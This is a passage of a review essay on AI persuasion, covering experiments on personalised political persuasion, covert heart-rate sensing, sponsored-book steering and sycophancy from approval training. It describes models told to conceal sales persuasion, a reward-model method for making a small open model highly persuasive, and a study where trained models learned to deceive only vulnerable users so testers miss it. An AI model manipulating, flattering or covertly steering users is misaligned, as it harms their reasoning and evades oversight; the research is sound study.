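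In the second experiment, readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts as about equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), but rated its mismatched posts, which were tailored to the wrong profile, at only 4.55. Tailoring messages to guessed traits could therefore make them less persuasive, since Zaman and Garimella found that such guesses are often wrong.

### The debates behind the 81 per cent figure

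Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran 600 short online debates with 900 people for *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They assigned each participant a topic, such as whether pupils should wear uniforms, and a side to argue, regardless of their own view. The opponent was another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

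People who debated GPT-4 when it had the six facts had 81.2 per cent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human who didn't have those facts. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If GPT-4 and the human were equally persuasive, each would come out ahead in half of the comparisons that had a winner, which is odds of 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 81.2 per cent makes them 1.812 to 1, which means GPT-4 came out ahead in 1.812 / (1.812 + 1) = 64.4 per cent of those comparisons. Newspapers and later papers often quote this figure, which leaves out ties.

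This comparison is between GPT-4 with the six facts and a human without them, so the figure combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of using GPT-4. Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts. Without them, GPT-4's odds were 21.9 per cent higher than a human's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The facts therefore multiplied GPT-4's odds by 1.812 / 1.219, or about 1.487.

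Salvi and colleagues called that difference statistically significant in both the working paper and the published article. They withdrew the claim in September 2026 because they had made a calculation error (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). The correct estimate is a 48.7 per cent rise in the odds, with a p-value of 0.07 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 2.9 per cent fall to a 127.6 per cent rise. Using the same conversion as above, this means tailored GPT-4 would beat untailored GPT-4 in about 60 per cent of decided comparisons, though the true figure could plausibly be from 49 to 69 per cent.

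Some researchers had already misread the larger number, 81.2 per cent, as the gain from personalisation. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), for example, used it that way in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* when they calculated how many people to recruit for their own experiment.

Opinions also moved only modestly. In the working paper, people who debated a human moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent on the five-point scale, probably because arguing a case had partly convinced them of it. People who debated GPT-4 when it had the six facts moved an average of 0.14 points towards it. On the topics that divided people most strongly, GPT-4's advantage over human debaters was not significant. Human debaters who had the same facts did no better than those who didn't, though they had only a few minutes to work out how to use them.

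### A much larger test in Britain

Detecting a small effect requires a large experiment. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and tested 19 models on 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then spent an average of nine minutes talking to a model that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

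The team personalised the models in three ways:

- They put the participant's opinion score and written explanation into the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the participant's opinion, explanation and nine further details (age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how much the issue mattered to them).
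- They gave the same information to a reward model that chose among several draft replies.

When the results are pooled, these methods added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments. The gain is almost certainly real, and it made the models about 5 per cent more persuasive. The 0.43 points are an average shift along the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

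Other changes did much more, as the accepted version by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reports.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing in pretraining | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Reward model added to open-weight models | 2.32 |
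| Conversation with GPT-4o, compared with reading its 200-word message | 2.94 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, compared with GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.50 |

The last row compares two versions of one model that are about the same size but that OpenAI trained differently after pretraining. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed.

In this experiment, the models in the comparison group had no profile, but they could still read what the participant wrote during about seven exchanges, including the participant's reasons. Because both groups of models could respond to the person, the 0.43 measures only the value of having the information in advance.

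Two of the eight persuasion strategies in the experiment tailored the argument to the listener, and both did significantly worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. In deep canvassing, the model draws out the listener's views before arguing. In moral reframing, it ties the position to the listener's own moral values.

### Facts, many of them wrong

The most successful strategy was to supply a lot of information. The team counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that strategies with more claims changed people's views more, by about 0.3 of a point per claim. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten otherwise. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions.

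The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so something else that the instructions changed could be responsible. Better evidence comes from a later experiment that limited how much the AI could write. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and had weeks to prepare, but the AI still moved people 4.6 points further. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters they had coached on its methods fell from 4.1 points to nothing.

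This does not prove that facts alone explain the advantage, because shorter replies also have less room for other things, such as explanation and courtesy. But it fits the earlier finding, and it makes it unlikely that the advantage comes from skill at reading people, because the slower AI should have kept that skill.

Across all the British conversations in the 2025 work, fact-checking software rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Under the same instructions to use facts, GPT-4.5's share of accurate claims fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another.

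The falsehoods were probably not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one open-weight model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model instructed to produce many facts seems to run out of accurate ones. The reader still ends up with false beliefs, whether or not those claims changed her mind. El-Sayed and colleagues would class this as harm to her reasoning, even though nobody told the model to deceive her.

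### How a small model became a strong persuader

In one of the more troubling results from the British experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a reward model to choose replies from Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight Meta model small enough to run on a good laptop. On its own, Llama moved opinions by about 6 points. With the reward model, it moved them by about 9, at least as much as the August 2024 GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model.

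To build the reward model, the team fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o to predict the final shift in a participant's opinion from an unfinished conversation. They trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations where they knew how far the participant's opinion had moved. Each time a new participant sent a message, Llama drafted at least 12 replies. The reward model scored every draft, and the software sent only the one predicted to move the participant's opinion most. Llama's weights didn't change at this stage.

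Choosing among drafts helps only if some are better than others. Commercial models tend to write much the same reply each time, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest this is why the method helped them so little.

They conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. This is partly right. A small open-weight model can write the messages, and no company can switch it off. But the judge in this experiment was GPT-4o, which the team trained through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so OpenAI could in principle have refused. The training data also took about 8,400 hours of people's time, from 56,283 conversations of nine minutes each, with opinions measured before and after every one. A propagandist would have to collect similar data or obtain someone else's, and would need an open-weight judge to avoid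 relying on OpenAI. Nothing suggests that such a judge would be impossible to train, but the experiment did not include one.

A firm with a popular chatbot is better placed because it already has the conversations and the computing power, though it would still need a way to tell when a user had changed her mind.

Dalmiere and colleagues used a cheaper method, training adapters for a modified version of the same Llama model, first on conspiracy websites and then on persuasive arguments from the AI developer Anthropic. They had 835 Americans read the model's texts on ten political questions. The persuasion training made the texts more effective than those of the model trained only on conspiracy websites, by 0.30 of a standard deviation, a small to moderate gain. A third stage of training added no further gain. In the British experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning models on successful conversations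 had no significant effect. The results may differ because a model just trained to imitate conspiracy websites is probably easy to improve.

The experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues cannot isolate the effect of tailoring, because every AI-written text in it drew on the reader's profile. But GPT-4's personalised texts moved readers no further than a neutral text did, so personal details alone are not enough to make a message persuasive.

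### Answering a person's own reasons

In the best-known example of an AI responding to people's stated beliefs and reasons, Costello and colleagues (2024) asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a short conversation. Caffier and colleagues summarise the result as a fall of about 20 per cent in belief among 2,190 believers, which lasted two months. This was a fall in the average strength of belief, so most participants still believed the theory to some extent.

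This is a large effect on beliefs that many psychologists had thought almost immune to argument. It shows that a tailored conversation can work, but not how much the tailoring contributed, because the comparison group talked to the AI about something unrelated and nobody received a general rebuttal of the theory. Such a rebuttal might well do worse, since someone who doubts the Moon landings because of the shadows in the photographs will not be satisfied by an explanation of how the astronauts survived radiation.

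The result is also compatible with the small effect in Britain. If people change their minds because of accurate, relevant information, knowing a person's reasons helps the model choose which information to present. The British participants could state their reasons during the chat even if the model had not received them beforehand, so supplying them in advance added little.

### An experiment on Reddit

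Nearly all this evidence comes from paid volunteers who knew they were in a study. A notorious exception took place on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In 2025, the forum's moderators revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had been posting AI-written comments there without telling users. Some accounts claimed invented identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. For one group of comments, a second model first used the posting history of the person being answered to guess their age, gender, politics and other traits.

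The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did, but that the tailored comments did only slightly better than generic ones. The team decided not to publish after the moderators and Reddit protested. The results are weak evidence, because other researchers could not check them properly and the forum attracts people who are willing to be persuaded. The invented identities also make it hard to say how much of the success came from the arguments. Still, the small gap between tailored and generic comments is consistent with the British experiments.

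### Adapting to a person's pulse

Unlike a general profile, sensors can track a person's reactions while she reads. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people in virtual reality headsets talk to GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In half the conversations, the software passed their heart rate and pupil size to the model, with instructions to infer their state of mind, adapt its tone and not mention the signals. Participants learned about this only halfway through the session.

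In the hidden phase, participants rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across the whole session, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without. Their opinions shifted 0.57 of a point more on the seven-point scale when the chatbot had the signals.

These differences are large for an experiment on tailoring, but the signals may not have caused them. When the researchers switched off the sensing, they also removed the instruction to infer the person's state and choose a tone. With the sensing on, 68 per cent of the chatbot's replies contained a question, compared with 92 per cent with it off, so the chatbot was asserting more. That alone might have made it seem more convincing. Giving the model someone else's heartbeat data, with the same instructions, would show whether the signals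 themselves made the difference.

After participants learned about the sensing, its advantage in the ratings shrank to 0.33 of a point. This may be because disclosure protects people, or because participants were tired or bored, since disclosure always came before the last two conversations. Their opinions moved about as much after disclosure as before it. The hidden phase is a clear case of manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account, because participants could not have noticed that readings of their pupils were being used to shape the argument.

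### Why the results differ

The table sets out what each team actually compared.

| Experiment | What the message was fitted to | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profile | Unmatched messages, including generic ones | 20 of 33 tests significant |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, sex, politics, religiosity | Generic posts | No gain in donations, then a small one |
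| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 without the facts | Odds 48.7% higher, not significant |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Opinion, reasons and, in some tests, nine other details | The same models without them | 0.43 points out of 100 |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | The same model without signals or instructions to adapt | 0.57 points on a seven-point scale |

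Chance explains much of the difference between the GPT-4 debates and the British result. There were too few debates to tell a large effect from a tiny one, and their corrected interval includes effects as small as the one in Britain, so the two results do not contradict each other.

The choice of outcome probably matters too, but tailoring does not consistently affect ratings more than opinions or behaviour. In the study by Wei and colleagues, participants changed their ratings of the chatbot more than their opinions. But in the second donation experiment, tailored posts raised more money overall, while GPT-4.5's tailored posts earned no higher ratings than its generic ones.

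Richer data does not explain the pattern. The British models were given people's opinions, reasons and nine personal details but gained very little persuasiveness from them, while GPT-4 was given only six demographic facts and may have gained more.

A more promising explanation is that tailoring adds less when the untailored message is already strong. In the debates, Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for evidence, so the choice of angle may have mattered more. Matz and colleagues also compared their tailored messages with fairly simple alternatives. A model that can produce 25 facts in one conversation will probably mention something relevant to most people, even without a profile of them. However, Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring in written messages, where a profile should have helped more if this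 explanation is right.

An untailored model can also gather information about a person during a conversation, which can reduce the advantage of having a profile. The two main experiments differed in how much participants revealed. In Britain, participants discussed their real opinions, so the model could learn about them. In the GPT-4 debates, participants argued for randomly assigned sides, so their messages revealed little about what they thought, and the six facts were nearly all the information GPT-4 had about them. A profile should help more in that situation, but no team has deliberately varied whether participants argue for their own views.

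Publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to favour positive results, is harder to assess. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies comparing AI with human persuaders and found no overall difference in persuasiveness. One test for publication bias found signs of it and another did not. Only one of their 12 estimates came from a personalised condition, so the analysis cannot be used to tell whether failed experiments on tailoring are missing. The British result is the least likely to be affected, because the team registered the experiments in advance and a sample of that size would have been worth publishing whatever the result.

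On current evidence, giving a model a short profile of the person before a political conversation makes it slightly more persuasive on average. The benefit may be larger for short messages, where the model cannot ask questions, but the experiments that found a larger benefit are smaller or lack a clean comparison. A campaign that already uses a capable chatbot would gain more from improving the chatbot's instructions than from getting better data about voters.

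### What nobody has tested

The most detailed profile in these experiments consisted of an opinion, a short explanation and nine details that a participant had supplied for the purpose. None of the experiments gave a persuader the more intimate details that an assistant with memory gathers over months of conversations.

It is unclear whether access to a person's long chat history would make a model more persuasive. The history might contain concerns that the person would never mention in a political chat, such as a debt or a sick parent. But knowing people better will not help much if most of them respond to the same facts. Memory systems also overlook relevant details and store mistakes. A good experiment would recruit people with long chat histories and randomly give the model a participant's own history, a stranger's history or none. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect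 of knowing the person, because the model would have the same amount of text and the same instructions in both.

Trust is another gap in the evidence, because participants usually talked to the chatbot once, for a few minutes, and had no reason to rely on it. People who have taken advice from the same assistant for a year may question it less. The British team found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a single conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. They did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, or weaken as people grow used to the arguments.

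The researchers also decided when each conversation took place. A company that sees someone's messages every day could choose an opportune moment, like the psychiatrist whom Susser and colleagues imagine. An experiment that varies only the wording would not measure the effect of timing, or of using personal data to decide whom to approach. Choosing whom to approach could help a campaign a great deal even if every person then received the same message.

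## Assistants that steer users towards a sponsor's products

Advertisers can already pay to reach users at some of the moments that those experiments left out. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), an announcement aimed largely at advertisers, describes ChatGPT users explaining "what matters to them, and the constraints they face" as they work towards a decision.

Suppose a walker tells an assistant that she has a bad knee and $200 to spend, and asks which boots to buy. The assistant should use those facts to find boots that suit her, but if its owner earns money from one brand, it could use them to make that brand sound right for her instead. Both answers would mention her knee, so she would struggle to tell which kind she had been given.

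Search engines have the same conflict of interest but fewer ways to act on it. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* points out that a search query expresses what someone wants in compressed form. Search adverts also sit apart from the ordinary results, and people can scroll past or block them, though many still fail to recognise them. In a conversation, the model that answers the question can also choose which products to mention, how favourably to describe them and what to leave out.

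### An experiment with sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how much difference this makes. Two of the three had also worked on the GPT-4 debates. They ran two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books, and preregistered both by recording their methods and predictions in advance.

Each participant chose one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 with an average price of $7.40. Software secretly marked one book in five as sponsored at random, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest talked to one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. Each time a model searched the catalogue, it received the five closest matches, one of them sponsored.

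There were five conditions:

- Search placement: the search page ranked sponsored books first, without a label.
- Chat placement: the model showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- Persuasion: the researchers also told the model to persuade participants to pick the sponsored book.
- Labelled persuasion: the model had the same goal, but the researchers warned participants that it would promote some products and put a "Sponsored" label on them.
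- Concealed persuasion: the researchers told the model to persuade participants and to hide that it was doing so.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 pp |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 pp |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 pp |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 pp |
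| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 pp |

If people had chosen at random, 20 per cent would have picked a sponsored book. The chat placement and persuasion conditions give the cleanest comparison because they used the same interface and differed only in the model's instructions. Instructing the model to persuade raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 points. Moving from a search page to a chat added only 4.4 points, which could be chance, so the conversational format did little by itself. The five models did not differ significantly, but with about 80 people per model in each condition, only a large difference would have been detectable.

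After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues infer that the models had produced genuine conviction, but this seems too strong. The books typically cost about seven dollars, yet most people in every condition took the dollar, so those whom a model had steered may have cared as little about their books as everybody else did.

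The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share of people keeping their book fell by five points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it now gave it up. Some may have done so because the explanation presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI.

### What the labels did

The label and warning together lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points. The difference was not statistically significant, but the published standard errors imply a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 12.5 points to a rise of 1.1, so an effect can't be ruled out. Even the largest fall in that range would have removed little more than a third of the increase caused by persuasion.

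This comparison is also between two separate experiments. The unlabelled persuasion took place in January 2026, and the labelled version began on 9 February, the day OpenAI started testing adverts in ChatGPT. If the publicity made people warier of chatbots that sell things, the label's effect was even smaller than it appears.

To measure detection, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's score was the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing. In the persuasion condition, 22.3 per cent noticed something and their answers were 80.1 per cent accurate, giving an overall score of 17.9 per cent (0.223 × 0.801). The score is low mainly because most participants noticed nothing.

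With labels, the score was 35.1 per cent. Someone who saw the label but thought the recommendation fair could have reported no bias and scored zero, so the low score does not necessarily mean that most people overlooked the label. Salvi and colleagues similarly suspect that people noticed the label but did not apply it to what the chatbot was telling them. The models occasionally made this worse by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

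### Why concealment lowered both persuasion and detection

Salvi and colleagues identified six sales tactics that the models used to promote a book and five that they used to disparage one. They had three language models check every description for each tactic, and counted a tactic only when all three agreed. The next table gives the difference in how often the models used each tactic for sponsored books and for other books. For example, under open persuasion the models linked a sponsored book to the reader's tastes 65 percentage points more often than a rival book. The last column estimates how much more likely a participant was to choose a sponsored book if the model used the tactic completely one-sidedly rather than even-handedly.

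| Tactic | Persuasion | Concealed persuasion | Associated rise in choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking the book to the reader's tastes | +65 pp | +33 pp | 11.8 pp |
| Adding caveats and warnings | −55 pp | −38 pp | 20.9 pp |
| Giving only a flat description | −42 pp | −8 pp | 18.9 pp |

When persuading openly, the models wrote 67 more words about the sponsored book than about its rivals. A gap that large makes a model more convincing but also easier to catch. When the researchers told the models to hide their purpose, the gap shrank to 29 words and the models described the rival books more fairly. Participants then had less reason to suspect the model or to prefer the sponsored book.

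Concealment cut the share choosing a sponsored book by 20.5 points. By a rough estimate from the table, less tailoring accounts for 0.32 × 11.8 = 3.8 of those points, fuller descriptions of rival books for 0.34 × 18.9 = 6.4, and fewer warnings for 0.17 × 20.9 = 3.6. Salvi and colleagues estimated that all eleven tactics together, some of which worked in the opposite direction, account for 11.8 points. These estimates reflect associations, because the models chose their own tactics in response to each conversation.

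When the persuasion was concealed, participants still chose sponsored products at twice the rate expected by chance, and fewer than 15 per cent noticed it. A company that wanted to steer its users for years might reasonably accept fewer sales to avoid detection.

### How much of this was personalisation

Tailoring was common but probably not the main reason persuasion worked. By the same arithmetic, it contributed 0.65 × 11.8, or about 8, of the 34 points that persuasion added over chat placement. Even that may be too high, because a book that suited someone's tastes would be easier to tailor a pitch for, and she would be more likely to choose it anyway. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of tailoring because it had no condition in which the model tried to persuade people without it. The models also had no memory or profile to draw on, only what participants told them during the session.

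Tailoring played a small part, much as it did in the British political experiments, but the rest of the mechanism looks different. The most persuasive models in the political experiments supplied a great many facts. The models recommending books used less analytical language for sponsored books than for others, and the tactics most strongly associated with success were criticising the alternatives or neglecting them. Demonstrably false praise was rare, and only three points more common for sponsored books. Most of the harm to people's reasoning therefore came from selective emphasis, which is hard to spot in a single answer.

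Real shoppers may be harder to steer. Participants were choosing only one cheap e-book, and the researchers asked them not to look the books up elsewhere, which removed an obvious defence. Someone buying a car would presumably check. On the other hand, a real advertiser could promote a product to the people it suits best, whereas the researchers assigned sponsorship at random. The researchers also told the models to promote the books, so the results show what a company could do with its assistant but are not evidence that any company does it.

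### Adverts in chatbots at the end of 2026

ChatGPT is the largest test of how companies will behave when their assistants carry adverts. OpenAI began showing adverts in the United States in February, and its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers by October. Adverts can appear on the free plan and on Go, a subscription that cost $8 a month in the United States when Fortune (2026) reported the plans. OpenAI does not show them on more expensive plans or to accounts that it identifies as belonging to under-18s.

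OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a page for users, explains that the system always considers the current chat when choosing which adverts to show. If a user has personalised adverts switched on, it can also use past chats, memory and the adverts she has clicked or hidden. With personalisation off, users still see adverts, but the system chooses them using only the current chat and basic details such as general location. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised adverts in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

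EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT selects adverts. Software searches for adverts that match the conversation, much as a memory system retrieves stored facts. A language model also reads the conversation and suggests adverts. Both processes are separate from the system that writes the answer.

In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that adverts will not influence answers, that it will label them clearly, and that advertisers will see only totals such as views and clicks. OpenAI also keeps adverts away from conversations about health or politics. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights questions whether a model can recognise every sensitive topic. The doubt is reasonable, because a request for the cheapest flight tomorrow may come from someone travelling to a funeral.

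If OpenAI keeps these promises, its design resembles chat placement, with the added protections of a label and a position outside the answer. The experiment suggests that such adverts would steer people only slightly. But ChatGPT's answers could still create opportunities for advertising without favouring any particular advertiser. For example, advice on choosing a new tent gives a better opening for an advert than advice on patching the old one. There is no evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to prefer answers that encourage buying, but it would profit from doing so, because most of its advertisers' campaigns are now charged by the click or aim for a result such as a sale.

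ChatGPT's advertising is also changing quickly. In February, OpenAI promised guardrails against narrow targeting. By August it was offering advertisers "custom audiences", which in the trade usually means lists of people a firm already knows. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks an advert can start a separate, labelled conversation with an agent that a business pays for. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that selected American advertisers were testing the format. This is closer to labelled persuasion, although the user has chosen to talk to the business's agent, which may make her more sceptical than participants who were asking for advice.

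Google had tested adverts in AI Mode, the chatbot version of its search engine, but had put none in the Gemini app by early December. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google is preparing to add them. The listing, found by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, is for a director to build models that combine clues from several messages to tell when someone might want to buy something. It also requires paid content to be clearly distinguishable. Anthropic, by contrast, has run a campaign with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", quoted in *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (Intelligibberish, 2026).

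### Agents that do the shopping

An assistant that buys things for its user has less need to persuade anyone. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that books, buys and negotiates for its user. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as secure and private. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta promised to keep the agent's conversations away from advertising.

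A shopping agent can favour some sellers even if it shows no adverts. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes an instruction file for Muse, reported by the publication State of Brand. The file limits Muse to checking three web stores per request, has it favour well-known merchants, and allows checkout inside the chat only for items in Meta's own catalogue. Some of these rules have innocent explanations, since well-known shops are less likely to be fraudulent and checking every store would be slow. But the rules also reward merchants who list their goods with Meta, and a small shop that Muse never checks cannot make a sale through it.

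In the book experiment, participants at least saw the four rivals the model neglected. A user who relies on an agent may see only its selection. Google's Gemini can operate food and ride apps in several countries, and the user confirms the final order (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*). Confirmation protects her from an order she doesn't want, but it doesn't reveal a cheaper restaurant that Gemini passed over. Google has also invited other companies to connect their apps to Gemini and Search, without saying what fees it will charge or how it will rank the apps (Rijo, 2026, *Google opens preview for third-party apps inside Search and Gemini*).

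*Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Yet *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Muse reached the top of the App Store within weeks. Both reports could be right, because people can install an agent without giving it a credit card.

### What advertising pays for

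The case for adverts is that they pay for computing that most users don't pay for. The venture capital firm a16z (2026), which has an interest in the industry's growth, argues that advertising is the best way to bring an internet service to the largest number of people. OpenAI makes the same argument for ChatGPT's free tier, where users can refuse adverts but then get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. For someone who cannot afford a subscription, a labelled advert under a good answer may well be better than a worse answer or none.

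However, adverts do not yet pay for much of this. At the end of August, OpenAI's advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, which works out at less than a dollar a year per user. That figure will probably rise as the adverts reach more countries, but such a low figure gives OpenAI a strong reason to seek more money from each conversation.

The Canadian internet-policy clinic CIPPIC argues that this pressure will eventually affect the answers, and calls OpenAI's promise of independence "a marketing pitch, not an obligation". Its prediction that only bad outcomes can follow goes further than the evidence, but it is right that users are relying on a promise. Few participants in the book experiment noticed that a model was steering them, so users could not easily check whether the promise was being kept.

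### Separating advice from promotion

Labels are the usual remedy for hidden advertising, and people need them to know who is paying. But the experiment gives little reason to rely on them when the model has been instructed to persuade. A label and a warning reduced the choice of sponsored books by about 6 points, whereas the rate was 34 points lower when the model had no such instruction. A notice might work better if it described the model's behaviour, for instance by stating that the seller had paid for the assistant to recommend this book over the others, but the experiment did not test this.

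Salvi and colleagues suggest requiring companies to separate recommendations from commercial goals. Their results support this better than they support labels. The separation would have to cover training as well as instructions, because a company could train a model to give answers that lead to purchases without mentioning that goal in its prompt.

They also propose independent audits of prompts and behaviour. Auditors are better placed than users to detect steering, because each user sees only her own conversations. Even when concealing their persuasion, the models wrote an average of 29 more words about sponsored books and linked them to the reader's tastes far more often. Anyone with a list of the sponsors and a few hundred transcripts could find that pattern. Their remaining proposal, limits on particular sales tactics, looks weaker, because the models toned down several tactics at once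 when concealing their persuasion and two in five participants still chose a sponsored book.

Transcripts would not be enough to audit agents that shop, because much of the steering could happen before the agent writes anything. An auditor would also need a record of which shops the agent considered, which it skipped, and what each paid.

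## Assistants that adapt to please: agreement, narrowing and attachment

In the experiments on politics and books, researchers told the models what to persuade people of, but an assistant can also influence its users without being given such a goal. Developers train chatbots partly on approval, such as a rater's choice between two answers or a user's thumbs-up, and people sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them. This training can therefore produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. An assistant can more easily produce answers that a user will approve of when the prompt already contains that user's opinions and worries.

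### What models learn from approval

Suppose that 98 out of 100 users approve of honest advice and dislike flattery, while the other two approve only when the assistant tells them what they want to hear. An assistant that treats everyone the same earns 98 approvals by being honest and two by flattering. One that can tell the two groups apart can earn all 100 by flattering only the two users who want it.

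Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users with reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users where this raised the ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everybody else. A tester who reads 20 conversations at random would then have a 67 per cent chance (0.98^20) of seeing none with a vulnerable user, which makes the problem hard to find. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows a risk of the training method but does not measure how any product behaves.

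OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The update changed the default personality that everybody received, so the sycophancy didn't depend on memory. OpenAI's remedies included more personalisation features, which it said would give users greater control.

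Approval from human raters may be a weaker cause than this episode suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human ratings, counting agreement as inappropriate only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. In the collection with the largest effect, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Raters often favoured agreement where the user was right. On mistaken moral claims, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in one collection and trailed by 2.3 points in another.

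Developers also use language models to grade answers, which can introduce sycophancy by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write marking schemes for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained versions of a small Llama model on 20 such schemes and on 20 others that stressed the opposite of each value. Versions trained on the first set agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for the second. The gap is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce a gap. Values picked at random gave mixed results.

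### Agreement rises when the model has a profile

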